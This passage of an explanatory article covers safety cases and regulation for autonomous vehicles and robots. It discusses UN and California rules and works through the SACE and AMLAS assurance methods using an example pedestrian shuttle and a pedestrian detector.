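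The reactions layer handles low-level control, such as keeping a drone steady in a gust of wind. The rules layer handles well-defined requirements, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer handles broader considerations, which matter most when the rules conflict or don't fit the situation. For example, a drone with a failing motor might have to enter forbidden airspace to avoid coming down on a crowd.

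For conventional aircraft, engineers certify the autopilot, examiners test whether the pilot knows the rules, and everyone relies on the pilot's judgement for the rest. An autonomous drone has to control its own flight, follow the rules and exercise judgement, so its certifiers need a way to deal with each.

For the office robot, braking belongs to the reactions layer, and established control engineering and trials can deal with it. "Never enter the stairwell" belongs to the rules layer. If the decision software is explicit enough, a program can check every reachable state and confirm that none breaks the rule. The principles layer covers whether the robot should move into the stairwell if it is blocking the corridor during a fire, and someone will have to argue for an answer. The framework suggests that one machine may need more than one form of methodology, with detailed rules for the bottom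 layer and more argument towards the top.

This approach works best for systems whose designers keep the layers separate. Some driverless cars use a single network that turns camera images more or less directly into steering and braking, so there may be no separate rules layer for a certifier to inspect. Regulators haven't settled how to handle these designs. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists such "end-to-end systems" on the agenda of a United Nations working group due to meet in The Hague in December 2026.

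### The United Nations rules of June 2026

Regulators for automated vehicles mostly combine the forms. Britain, for example, plans to use its draft principles alongside technical approval that would require a safety case. The European Union sets performance requirements and tests for fully automated vehicles, but considers the systems too complex to assess by these alone. So it also requires manufacturers to demonstrate in documentation that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

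In June 2026, United Nations committees approved two closely related sets of rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. The first, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, comes under a 1998 agreement. Each member country then starts its own process for taking some or all of such a regulation into national law, as the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The second, UN Regulation No. 185, comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. According to the notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

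UN Regulation No. 185 and the GTR both require a safety case in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An approval authority reviews the case under Regulation No. 185, while the reviewer under the GTR depends on the country.

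According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, the manufacturer must define its safety objectives, identify and mitigate hazards, and show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. The safety case must also show that the system can safely perform the whole driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

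UN News (2026) reports that, in addition to the safety case, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system covering the driving system's full life, and must prove that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They must also monitor their vehicles after deployment and fit them with equipment that records safety-relevant data.

The drafters deliberately left much open. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The rules also do not specify what a competent and careful driver would do. A proposed amendment to the accompanying guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers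 explain how they determine and apply this standard. They could use one approach or several, and no single approach would be presumed better.

This freedom can change how a particular car is judged. The car in the earlier example hits a child at about 12 mph when the child appears 8 metres ahead. Suppose the manufacturer's model of a competent and careful driver also travels at 20 mph but takes a full second to react, twice as long as the car. The modelled driver travels 8.9 metres before braking and hits the child at 20 mph, so the car easily outperforms it.

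Another manufacturer might assume that a careful driver slows to 12 mph beside parked vans. With the same one-second reaction time and brakes, this driver stops in about 7.4 metres without touching the child, so the car fails by that standard. Both models look defensible, and a manufacturer has an obvious reason to prefer the first. The authority reviewing the case would need to notice that choice and challenge it.

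The rules' own drafters do not regard them as finished. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* shows that the UN working group put the safety-case requirements on its list of existing items that need amendment or improvement, and its new mandate, as GlobalAutoRegs reports, foresees at least two rounds of amendments. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework. (The FIA is the international federation of motoring organisations.)

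China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the Chinese regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published the resulting mandatory standard on 30 July and that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### California's rules of April 2026

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer that applies for a deployment permit must submit "a comprehensive description of a safety case", together with a description of the evidence. The case has to address five subjects:

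- functional safety, which broadly means safety when something malfunctions
- safety of the intended function, which is the territory of ISO 21448
- artificial intelligence safety
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The description must also include the "core safety information elements" listed in the state's testing rules, and the manufacturer must justify leaving out any that don't apply. This resembles the approach of UL 4600, in that the company writes its own argument under headings set by the regulator.

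California also has some plain rules. Before deploying ordinary cars, a manufacturer must have driven at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended operating domain. Low-speed vehicles require 10,000 miles. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that manufacturers test first with a safety driver on board and then without a driver, completing the required mileage in each phase. Heavy vehicles require 500,000 miles per phase, some of which manufacturers can drive outside the state.

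Anyone can check a mileage figure, but it is weak evidence of safety by itself. A typical American motorist drives 50,000 miles in about four years, and plenty of mediocre drivers go that long without a serious crash. The mileage requirement makes more sense as a minimum level of experience, with the safety case providing most of the evidence that the system is safe.

A company that later wants to change certain terms of its permit, such as where its cars operate, must submit an updated safety case and complete more test miles, usually 25,000.

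The rules require manufacturers to address each of the five subjects "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices", but don't specify which ones. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so the department wants manufacturers to state clearly which standards and methods they applied. The department singled out AI safety because machine learning has its own risks, which industry frameworks increasingly address separately. After receiving comments from interested parties, it also dropped the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case because manufacturers must keep refining the document.

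Requiring a description instead of the full case is more debatable. The DMV reasoned, surely correctly, that the supporting evidence may be highly technical and voluminous. But a description written by the developer may not reveal what the developer overlooked. In the robot example, a good summary of the braking trials would have made the argument look sound. The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts, so the value of its review depends heavily on how often it does so and how well it chooses its questions.

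California's provision on safety cases also sets no numerical level of acceptable risk, leaving this as open as the United Nations does. Inside Global Tech notes that robotaxi companies must meet the separate requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission as well as those of the DMV.

### Aviation, shipping and defence

Of these three sectors, aviation probably stays closest to rules. DO-178C remains the basis for conventional aircraft software, and in 2019 SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint group to write a process standard for machine learning in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning sets objectives and lists anticipated means of meeting them. Developers can use these means as a default or propose others.

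For many drone flights, operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. They estimate the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the result determines which safety objectives they must meet and how strong the evidence must be.

Shipping has moved towards objectives. The International Maritime Organization has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships that sets goals and functional requirements. Under its 2025 timetable, a voluntary version was due in 2026 and a mandatory one was due to take effect in 2032. Under the existing rules, a shipowner can ask the flag state (the country that registers the ship) to accept an unusual design as equivalent to a conventional one. The owner must then supply the supporting analysis, which amounts to an argument about a single ship.

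In defence, British contractors have to produce a safety case under Defence Standard 00-56, while the American standard MIL-STD-882E, from 2012, relies more on specified tasks. MIL-STD-882E classifies software by how much control the software has, with "autonomous" as the highest category. This category and the severity of a possible accident together determine how much analysis and testing the software needs.

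These differences make some sense. Airliners contain a great deal of fairly similar software, so it is worth agreeing on activities once and having everybody follow them. A navy may buy only four of a particular crewless vessel, and a rulebook written for those four would be expensive and soon out of date. Driverless cars fit neither case well, because manufacturers want to sell them in large numbers, like aircraft software, but their designs still differ about as much as those of experimental ships.

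## The SACE method for whole systems

Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) combines activities, written outputs and argument patterns into one method for a whole machine. Its developers launched it in 2022 as the first methodology with a detailed process for creating a safety case for an autonomous system, according to the University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022). Hawkins and colleagues issued the current manual, version 1.1, in July 2026. The manual uses "shall" for requirements and includes notes and examples only as explanation.

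Three of its 34 examples concern an autonomous shuttle, and with some made-up figures they are enough to follow the shuttle through all eight stages. Suppose a town wants to run one across a pedestrianised square, carrying ten passengers at up to 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h).

### The top-level argument

The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both inside and outside its defined operating context. This context consists of the operating domain, the tasks the system performs autonomously, and the scenarios it may encounter while performing them.

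The inside half of the argument is that the shuttle is sufficiently safe in the square because the team has mitigated every hazardous scenario there. The team did this by designing and building the shuttle to satisfy a safe operating concept, which specifies how the shuttle must behave.

Each link relies on a document that could be wrong. If the list of hazardous scenarios has gaps, the team could handle everything on it perfectly and still have a dangerous shuttle. So in the patterns, a small black square called an assurance claim point marks each place where the team must supply a separate argument for confidence in part of the main argument about the shuttle's risks. For the list, for instance, the separate argument covers how the team found and checked the scenarios. Many of the patterns in SACE are confidence arguments, because Hawkins and colleagues think uncertainty needs particular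 attention in autonomous systems.

The table sets out the eight stages.

| Stage | Activities | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | 1–4 | Concept for the system | Descriptions of its capabilities, domain and scenarios, with validation reports | The context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | 5–9 | Domain and scenarios | Analysis of decisions, list of hazardous scenarios, validation report | The team has identified all hazardous scenarios |
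| 3. Safe operating concept | 10–12 | Context, hazardous scenarios, meaning of "sufficiently safe" | The concept and a justification for it | The concept sufficiently mitigates every hazardous scenario |
| 4. Safety requirements | 13–15 | Requirements from the level above, current design | Requirements for this level and a justification | They capture the intent of the requirements above |
| 5. Design | 16–18 | Requirements for this level, design process | Design, log of decisions, justification, independent review | The design makes it possible to meet the requirements |
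| 6. Hazardous failures | 19–21 | Design and domain | Safety analysis, design changes, new requirements | The team acceptably manages failures that the design could cause |
| 7. Outside the context | 22–27 | Domain, features of the world outside it, model of transitions, risks that stakeholders accept | Analyses of excursions, boundary and transitions; a minimum risk strategy with evidence | The system remains sufficiently safe outside its context |
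| 8. Verification | 28–31 | Context, safe operating concept, requirements | Strategy, plan, log and results | Evidence shows that the system satisfies each requirement |

The team ends each stage by filling in that stage's argument pattern, but the stages overlap in practice. If design work in Stage 5 reveals an unnoticed hazard, the team returns to Stage 2 and then updates everything that depends on it.

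### Stage 1: the operating context

The team starts from an agreed concept for the shuttle, perhaps a set of use cases. In Activity 1, the team defines what the shuttle does by itself, which is to drive between four stops and open its doors. A steward puts down the ramp for wheelchair users. This division matters because the safety case has to cover the steward's tasks differently from the shuttle's.

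In Activity 2 the team describes the operating domain and checks both its scope and its level of detail. The shuttle's domain might include smooth paving, daylight, rain of up to 8 millimetres per hour, benches, and delivery vans before 10 a.m. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a shuttle in a pedestrian area to warn against an entry that reads simply "people". Children and adults differ in ways that affect safety, so each needs its own entry here, though it is generally difficult to decide how finely to divide entries. The team should also include things unrelated to the shuttle's task, such as dogs and skateboarders.

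In Activity 3 the team describes and validates operating scenarios. A scenario is a sequence of events, unlike a scene, which is a snapshot. "A family is sitting on a bench near stop 2" is a scene. It becomes a scenario when the shuttle approaches and one of the children gets up. Experienced people review the scenarios, perhaps using simulations to picture what the text means. The team can also compare its list with records from vehicles already in service.

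In Activity 4, the team fills in a very strong claim, that the relevant scenarios have been "completely and correctly identified". But the manual acknowledges that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment like an urban street, and the activity itself requires evidence only that the scenarios are sufficiently complete and correct. A sensible reviewer would probably hold the team to the weaker wording and ask what it did to look for omissions.

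### Stage 2: hazardous scenarios

In Activity 5, the team breaks each operating scenario into steps. Some steps are yes-or-no questions about the surroundings, such as whether anyone is in the shuttle's path. Others are decisions, such as whether to slow down. The team then marks the steps where the shuttle interacts with something in the operating domain.

In Activity 6 the team takes each decision and combines the real state of the world, the state that the software has registered, and the options available. Hawkins and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that meets an obstacle. Part of the same analysis for the shuttle might look like this:

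| Child in the path? | What the software has registered | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Child | Keep speed and direction | Collision |
| Yes | Child | Stop and wait | Safe for the child, but the shuttle may obstruct others |
| Yes | Nothing | Keep speed and direction | Collision |
| No | Child | Brake hard | A standing passenger may fall |
| No | Nothing | Keep speed and direction | Safe |

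A traditional analysis of a bus might well miss the fourth row, because drivers rarely brake for a child who isn't there. The team can also record how bad each outcome would be. Wet paving, for example, could make a collision worse by lengthening the braking distance.

In Activity 7, the team writes each hazardous scenario in a fixed form with an operating scenario, one or more environment states, and a decision. For example, the shuttle is following its route across the square (operating scenario) with a child in its path (environment state), and it maintains its current speed and direction (decision).

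This form leaves out what the software had registered, so the first and third rows of the table count as the same hazardous scenario. The child is in equal danger whether the software missed her or detected her and carried on. The cause matters later, when the team looks for a remedy. The York group has two companion methods for this stage, which McDermid and colleagues describe as bridges between SACE and the assurance of individual components. Teams use SAUS to find errors in the system's understanding of its surroundings, such as the missed child, and SADA to find decisions that would be undesirable even if that understanding were perfect.

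In Activity 8, the team validates the list through an independent review or more analysis, such as simulating the operating scenarios to check for new hazards. It then writes the confidence argument for the list as Activity 9.

### Stage 3: the safe operating concept

In Activity 10 the team writes the safe operating concept, which sets out how the shuttle must behave. It contains the definition of "sufficiently safe", safety requirements for the whole system, and, if necessary, one or more reduced operating domains.

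Hawkins and colleagues suggest a standard sentence structure for requirements, with keywords such as "while" for a continuing state and "when" for a trigger. The team could derive this requirement from the hazardous scenario above:

*While the shuttle is driving itself, when a person is in its path, the shuttle shall stop at least 1 metre short of them.*

The requirement describes behaviour that a bystander could observe. It doesn't mention brakes or cameras, because the team hasn't yet decided which parts will do what. But the team must still identify the assumptions behind it. Suppose the shuttle takes 0.5 seconds to react and slows at 2 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for standing passengers. From 4 metres per second, it travels 2 metres before braking and 4 metres while braking. To leave the 1-metre gap, it has to detect the person at least 7 metres ahead. The team documents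 and validates each of these assumptions.

A reduced operating domain adds restrictions under particular conditions, usually after something fails. In one of the manual's shuttle examples, the long-range sensors fail and the vehicle continues at a low maximum speed so it can take its passengers somewhere safe using only short-range sensors. If those sensors reach 3 metres, the shuttle has 2 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second, it travels 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking, so that is the highest speed limit the team could set. A team can also keep the same domain and restrict what the system does by itself, or do both.

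Activity 11 is to check that the concept deals with every hazardous scenario and is unambiguous. The system's future operators should take part, as well as its developers. One of the town's stewards might point out that a child could run into the path. If that happens 3 metres ahead, a shuttle moving at 4 metres per second can't stop in time, though it could at 2. So the team adds a requirement that the shuttle slow to 2 metres per second whenever a child is close to its path. The separate entry for children in the operating domain is useful here, because a shuttle that also slowed down for every adult nearby could spend most of a busy day at half speed.

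In Activity 12, the team claims separately for each hazardous scenario that the risk is sufficiently mitigated if the shuttle satisfies the concept.

### Stages 4 and 5: repeating the argument at each level

The whole shuttle is the top level of the design, which SACE calls tier 0. Tier 1 might contain the sensing system, the control software and the brakes, and tier 2 the parts of each. SACE doesn't fix the number of tiers. A camera the team buys ready-made needs no further breakdown, while the control software may need several more tiers.

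In Activity 13 the team divides each requirement among the parts at the next tier. For the requirement to stop 1 metre short, it might write that:

- the sensing system shall report any person up to 7 metres ahead within 0.3 seconds
- the control software shall order a stop within a further 0.1 seconds
- the brakes shall respond within another 0.1 seconds and slow the shuttle at 2 metres per second squared

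In Activity 14 the team checks whether meeting these three requirements would also satisfy the original one. The times add up to the 0.5 seconds that the calculation assumed, so the three requirements are sufficient on timing. Hawkins and colleagues want an explanation of this kind because a line in a spreadsheet linking one requirement to three others doesn't show that the three are enough. In Activity 15 the team adds this explanation to the argument.

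Suppose the only suitable sensing system on the market takes 0.5 seconds. The total becomes 0.7 seconds, and the shuttle needs 7.8 metres instead of 7. The team could look for a system with a longer range or cut the top speed to 3.6 metres per second. In either case, it must revise the requirements and keep each one traceable to the safe operating concept.

Requirements and design develop together. In Activity 16, the team designs the current tier and logs its main decisions. The team must consider robustness, which is the system's ability to keep working correctly in adverse situations that nobody specified, and fault tolerance, which is its ability to keep working correctly despite its own faults. It must also consider runtime monitoring, which checks the system's behaviour against set limits while it operates.

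Teams often duplicate parts to make a system more robust, but two identical cameras may miss the same child, so the shuttle's team might pair a camera with a laser scanner. Software needs different techniques. One is to test a program's output and switch to an alternative program if the output fails. Another is to run several independently designed programs and compare their outputs. The second is probably better for detecting people, since it's hard to write a simple test for whether a detector has missed someone.

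A monitor can also track slow changes. If the distance at which the shuttle first detects people falls from 12 metres to 9 over six months, the shuttle still meets the 7-metre requirement, but somebody should find out why the distance fell.

In Activity 17 the team justifies its decisions, and someone independent of the design work reviews the design for errors. For a high-risk system, the reviewer may need to come from another organisation. The team then completes the design argument in Activity 18.

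The argument takes the same form at every tier. The team claims that the design addresses each safety requirement. It supports each claim with test evidence at that tier, more detailed requirements at the next tier, or both. It also claims that it has managed any new hazards the design introduced. The team repeats this tier by tier until no part needs further design.

The repetition makes it harder to lose a requirement between the concept and the finished vehicle, but it creates a lot of work. If the shuttle has ten requirements at tier 0, and each leads to three at the next tier and three more for each of those, the team has 130 requirements (10 + 30 + 90), each needing its own claim. When a requirement applies to a machine-learned component, such as the software that distinguishes children from adults, the team can use AMLAS.

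### Stage 6: failures that the design introduces

In Activity 19 the team examines the design at each tier for dangerous behaviour that no requirement mentions.

Before a team has chosen specific components, it can use HAZOP, a technique from the process industries that applies a list of prompts to each part of a design. Hawkins and colleagues show how to adapt the prompts to perception. For "less", analysts consider how the system could detect fewer objects than are present, perhaps by registering two children holding hands as one. For "part of", the system might detect a pram but not the parent pushing it. They also suggest new prompts, including "erroneous but credible" for wrong information that looks believable. Once the team knows which components it will use, it can examine how each one is known to fail.

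In the manual's last shuttle example, the cameras that measure the distance to the footpaths work poorly when intense sunlight falls at an acute angle to the road. The shuttle may then drive too close to the footpath. No camera has broken, so a search only for broken parts would have missed the problem.

In Activity 20 the team chooses a remedy. It could change the design by using the laser scanner as well to measure the distance. It could change the operating concept by suspending the service when the sun is low, though in a northern town in December that might cancel most of the day's journeys. Or it could derive a new requirement, such as that the shuttle slow down when glare reaches a certain level.

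If the team changes the design, it has to repeat Activity 19, because the change may cause new failures. For example, the scanner might pick up reflections from wet paving. In Activity 21, the team argues that it has found the potential failures and sufficiently addressed each one.

### Stage 7: outside the operating context

SACE assures autonomous driving only within the operating domain, but no one can guarantee that the shuttle will always stay inside it. The weather may change suddenly. The shuttle may not recognise that it has crossed the boundary, or it may recognise this and have nobody to hand control to.

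In Activity 22 the team describes the important features of the world outside the domain and analyses what could go wrong there. Hawkins and colleagues admit that a team can analyse only the conditions it can imagine. For the shuttle, the obvious condition to analyse is rain heavier than 8 millimetres per hour.

In Activity 23 the team works out how the shuttle will recognise the boundary. The shuttle has no rain gauge, but a sensor switches its windscreen wipers to fast when rain reaches 6 millimetres per hour. The team can use that setting as a substitute, as in the manual's example of a car. The 2-millimetre margin allows for delay and error in the sensor, but it means the service will sometimes stop when the shuttle could have continued safely. The team has to consider four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and coming back in. In each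 case the shuttle might respond too early, too late or by mistake.

In Activity 24 the team examines the transitions. The shuttle can be inside or outside the domain, and driving itself or not, which gives four states and 12 possible transitions. Two should never occur because the shuttle would start driving itself outside the domain. Others are only a problem when they're repeated. In rain that hovers around 6 millimetres per hour, for example, the shuttle might stop and restart every minute. To prevent this, the team could require ten minutes of lighter rain before the shuttle sets off again.

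In Activity 25 the team defines and justifies a minimum risk strategy, which is what the system should do outside its domain to keep the danger as low as possible. A submersible that has gone too deep can return to its domain by rising, but the shuttle can't return to its own until the rain stops. Continuing at 2 metres per second to the next stop and waiting there is probably better than stopping immediately, which might block the route for fire engines or strand a passenger who needs the ramp.

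Handing control to a person is another option, but a weak one for this shuttle. Hawkins and colleagues mention evidence that a driver can take around 35 seconds to regain stable steering control of an autonomous car. At full speed the shuttle would travel 140 metres in that time, farther than the width of many squares. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and they lose skills they seldom use. McDermid and colleagues therefore intend this stage for situations where a handover is impracticable or unethical.

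The strategy must also account for which risks the people involved are prepared to accept. Often the engineers who judge a risk acceptable aren't the people exposed to it. Pedestrians in the square never chose to share it with a shuttle, so SACE has the team record and communicate the basis for accepting the risk.

In Activity 26, the team shows that the shuttle carries out the strategy, for instance by spraying the sensor with water on a test track. In Activity 27, the team assembles the argument from three claims: the shuttle detects when it is leaving the domain, remains sufficiently safe outside it, and remains safe while crossing the boundary in either direction.

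### Stage 8: verification, and what version 1.1 changed

In Activity 28 the team decides whether to use tests, formal verification, or both to show that the shuttle meets its requirements. Tests on the real vehicle in the real square provide directly relevant evidence, but they can't cover everything. Simulation covers more cases and puts nobody in danger, though the team then has to show that the simulator is realistic enough.

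Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of the system always has a particular property. The shuttle's team might prove that the control software orders a stop whenever the shuttle detects a person in its path within 7 metres. The proof would hold for every situation in the model, but the shuttle could still hit a child its sensors had missed. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal verification with caution and alongside tests.

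In Activity 29 the team plans the work and explains why it will be enough. The tests should cover each requirement, a sufficient range of conditions and scenarios, and rare but dangerous events. For the shuttle, testing two sizes of dummy, three states of the paving, four kinds of light and five directions of approach gives 120 combinations. Ten runs of each would make 1,200, so the team might do 100 runs on a track and simulate the rest. In Activity 30 the team carries out the plan and records the results, and in Activity 31 it completes the argument.

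Most of the changes in version 1.1 concern this stage. In version 1, which Hawkins and colleagues issued in July 2022, one verification log held the planned activities and the reasons for them. Version 1.1 moves these into a separate plan. The log now records who did what and when, what went wrong and how the team fixed it. The strategy must also explain how the activities together provide adequate verification.

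Version 1.1 adds claims to the argument pattern that the team carried out its tests and formal analysis in a sufficiently trustworthy manner. Suppose a technician repeats a failed braking test until the shuttle passes, then keeps only the last result. Under version 1 the argument could look complete, because it covered whether the shuttle had passed, whether the tests were sufficient and whether the test platform was representative. Under version 1.1 the team also has to justify how it ran the tests, and the log should show the failures.

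These changes are useful, but the revision left a mistake. According to the text, teams that use testing should develop claim G8.2, but in the new diagrams that claim belongs to formal verification. The other changes listed in version 1.1's change history are few and minor.

### What SACE leaves out and what it assumes

SACE covers only work a team does before deployment. The team should think ahead about operation and maintenance, but the manual gives no method for managing safety once the shuttle is carrying passengers. It also gives no method for building individual components.

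SACE also deals with one system at a time. If the town buys three shuttles, the team must consider how each one interacts with the other two, because the others are part of its surroundings. But if the shuttles coordinate, for example by agreeing which will cross a narrow passage first, the town will need other guidance on the hazards this creates.

Law and ethics are outside SACE's scope too, although they affect its conclusions. SACE takes an agreed definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input and doesn't explain how to reach one. Every claim that the team has "sufficiently mitigated" a risk depends on that definition. A town that chose a lax definition could follow all 31 activities correctly and still deploy a dangerous shuttle.

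The method also assumes that the developer already has a conventional safety process. That process must set requirements at several levels of the design, preserve their intent from one level to the next, assign them to components, verify them as the parts come together, and look for single causes that could make several parts fail at once. SACE adds what autonomy requires, so a fire in the shuttle's battery or a door that traps someone's arm belongs mainly to the conventional process. An established vehicle maker will have such a process, but a start-up that adopts only SACE could produce an impressive argument that the shuttle is safe around children in its path and still overlook the danger from its doors.

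Even within its scope, SACE is more specific about what a team must document than about how good the evidence must be. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach isn't precise about the level of evidence a safety case needs. So two teams could fill in the same patterns, one with results from 1,200 braking tests and the other with results from 50.

### Published applications

McDermid and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that people had more experience with AMLAS than with SACE. Two published applications of SACE come from the nuclear and defence sectors.

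Mulvana et al. (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, developed a safety case for a "Robotic Glovebox" that would process nuclear material. The glovebox would reduce the risk to operators by removing the need for manual work in high-risk areas. The robotic system was real and on trial for decommissioning work, but the AI was hypothetical. The exercise could therefore show how the argument fits together, but not whether evidence from a working AI would support it. The safety case also relied on design and safety work for the non-autonomous parts being done at the same time.

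SACE also depended on other engineering work in an underwater application. *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (King and Nair, 2025) describes a fast-paced programme to build a demonstration vessel, which its engineers had designed around shared models. The assurance team built on those models and combined SACE with model-based safety assurance to give the assurance case a clear structure for the autonomous parts. In both applications, much of the difficulty probably lies in connecting SACE to engineering work that has its own timetable and documents.

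People who work around the machine can create another difficulty. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects from the York programme that produced SACE. The projects weren't trials of SACE itself. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, had used a method to understand the wider system of people, tasks and organisations around the technology. Preston and colleagues want developers to consider factors such as workload, staffing and skills. In the square, the team could ask what happens if a rainstorm stops six shuttles at once and one remote operator is responsible for all of them. The team could raise this in Stage 7 of SACE, where the manual discusses handovers, but would have to study the operator's job to answer it.

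## The AMLAS method for machine-learned components

For machine-learned parts, such as the software that detects a child in the shuttle's path, the York group behind SACE wrote a companion method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in six stages and 17 activities. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises the last stage and adds a new worked example.

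### Data in place of a specification

Conventional braking software has a detailed specification, but nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian, because a single frame of high-definition video contains over 6 million numbers and no one knows how to state which combinations of them represent a person. Developers instead collect images, label the people in them, and run a training program that adjusts the model until its output matches the labels well.

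Gaps in the data tend to be where data matters most, because dangerous events are rare and few images show them. Filling a gap can also have side effects. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that fails more often on images with bright sunlight. The developers might collect more sunny images and retrain the model, which could also change how it handles all the other images.

A model can also do well by fitting the quirks of its training images, which engineers call overfitting. To detect this, AMLAS requires three separate data sets. Developers build models with the development data and compare them using the internal test data. The verification data stays hidden from the developers, because if they saw an image that the model got wrong, they could train it to get that image right without fixing the wider weakness.

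### The six stages

| Stage | What the team does | What it records | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component | Those requirements, and descriptions of the system, component and surroundings | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns them into measurable requirements for the model | The new requirements and the results of validating them | The new requirements capture the original ones, and the model satisfies them |
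| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the three data sets | Data requirements with a justification, a log of how the team produced the data, and validation results | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models, tests them and selects one | Development log and internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
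| 5. Model verification | Has independent people test the model on the hidden data, prove properties of it mathematically, or both | Verification log and results | The model satisfies each safety requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Puts the model into the system and tests the two together | Log of predicted errors and results of integration tests | The component still satisfies its safety requirements inside the system |

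As in SACE, the team fills in an argument pattern at the end of each stage and returns to earlier stages when it finds problems. The acceptable level of risk is an input to the method. The Stage 1 pattern also includes the explicit assumption that the wider safety process has correctly identified the requirements for the component. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before deploying it.

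### Detecting pedestrians at a crossing

The 2021 guidance uses a car approaching a crossing as an example throughout. In Stage 1, the car's team writes a requirement that, when the car is 50 metres away, the detection component shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. This requirement could apply equally to a detector that doesn't use machine learning.

In Stage 2 the team makes the requirement measurable. The detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person it finds. The guidance suggests that no box should be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. The two performance requirements are that the detector must place the person within 5 pixels of their actual position and must identify anyone present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The two robustness requirements are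 that it must perform as required across the expected range of lighting and must identify people whatever their pose.

These figures are illustrations, and a real team would have to check them against its camera. Suppose the camera has a 45-degree view and produces images 752 pixels wide. At 50 metres the image spans about 41 metres, so each pixel covers 5.5 centimetres. An error of 5 pixels is then about 28 centimetres, which may well be acceptable. But a person half a metre wide fills about 9 pixels, so the 10% limit would allow a box less than one pixel too wide, and the team would need a better camera or a looser limit.

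The accuracy figure can also hide missed pedestrians, because accuracy usually means the share of all images that a model judges correctly. If only 5% of the images contain a pedestrian, a detector that never reports one is 95% accurate and passes. The team therefore needs separate limits on missed pedestrians and false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on a single measure.

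In Stage 3, the team writes data requirements under four headings:

- Relevance: the data must match the conditions of use. For example, the images should come from a camera mounted where the car's camera will be, which rules out aerial views.
- Completeness: the data must cover the range of conditions, such as sunlight, cloud, rural roads lit by headlights, and street lighting.
- Accuracy: the labels must be right. If the detector has to locate people within 50 centimetres, the labellers need to know which part of the body to mark, and the guidance suggests the part closest to the road.
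- Balance: the data must contain enough examples of each relevant kind. The guidance warns of a model for detecting kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from men.

Neglecting the relevance of training data can lead to poor performance. Preston and colleagues cite a study in which software classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians when the images resembled its training data, but did significantly worse on other images.

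It is usually impossible to collect a complete dataset. In a road-sign example, 43 types of sign, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. The team has to identify which ones are missing from the data and explain why the gaps don't matter.

In Stage 5, the team must verify each requirement with at least one activity. Suppose the hidden data contains 10,000 images of pedestrians, 9,000 of them in daylight and 1,000 at dusk. The detector finds 95% of the people in daylight and 75% at dusk, which is 93% overall. It meets the performance target on average but fails the robustness requirement on lighting, and an assessor who saw only the overall figure would miss the failure. The team can also blur images by increasing amounts, as dirt on a lens would, to find out how much blur makes the detector start to fail.

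Mathematical proof is less useful here. A proof might show that the detector's result for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that this is little evidence of how well the detector works in rain.

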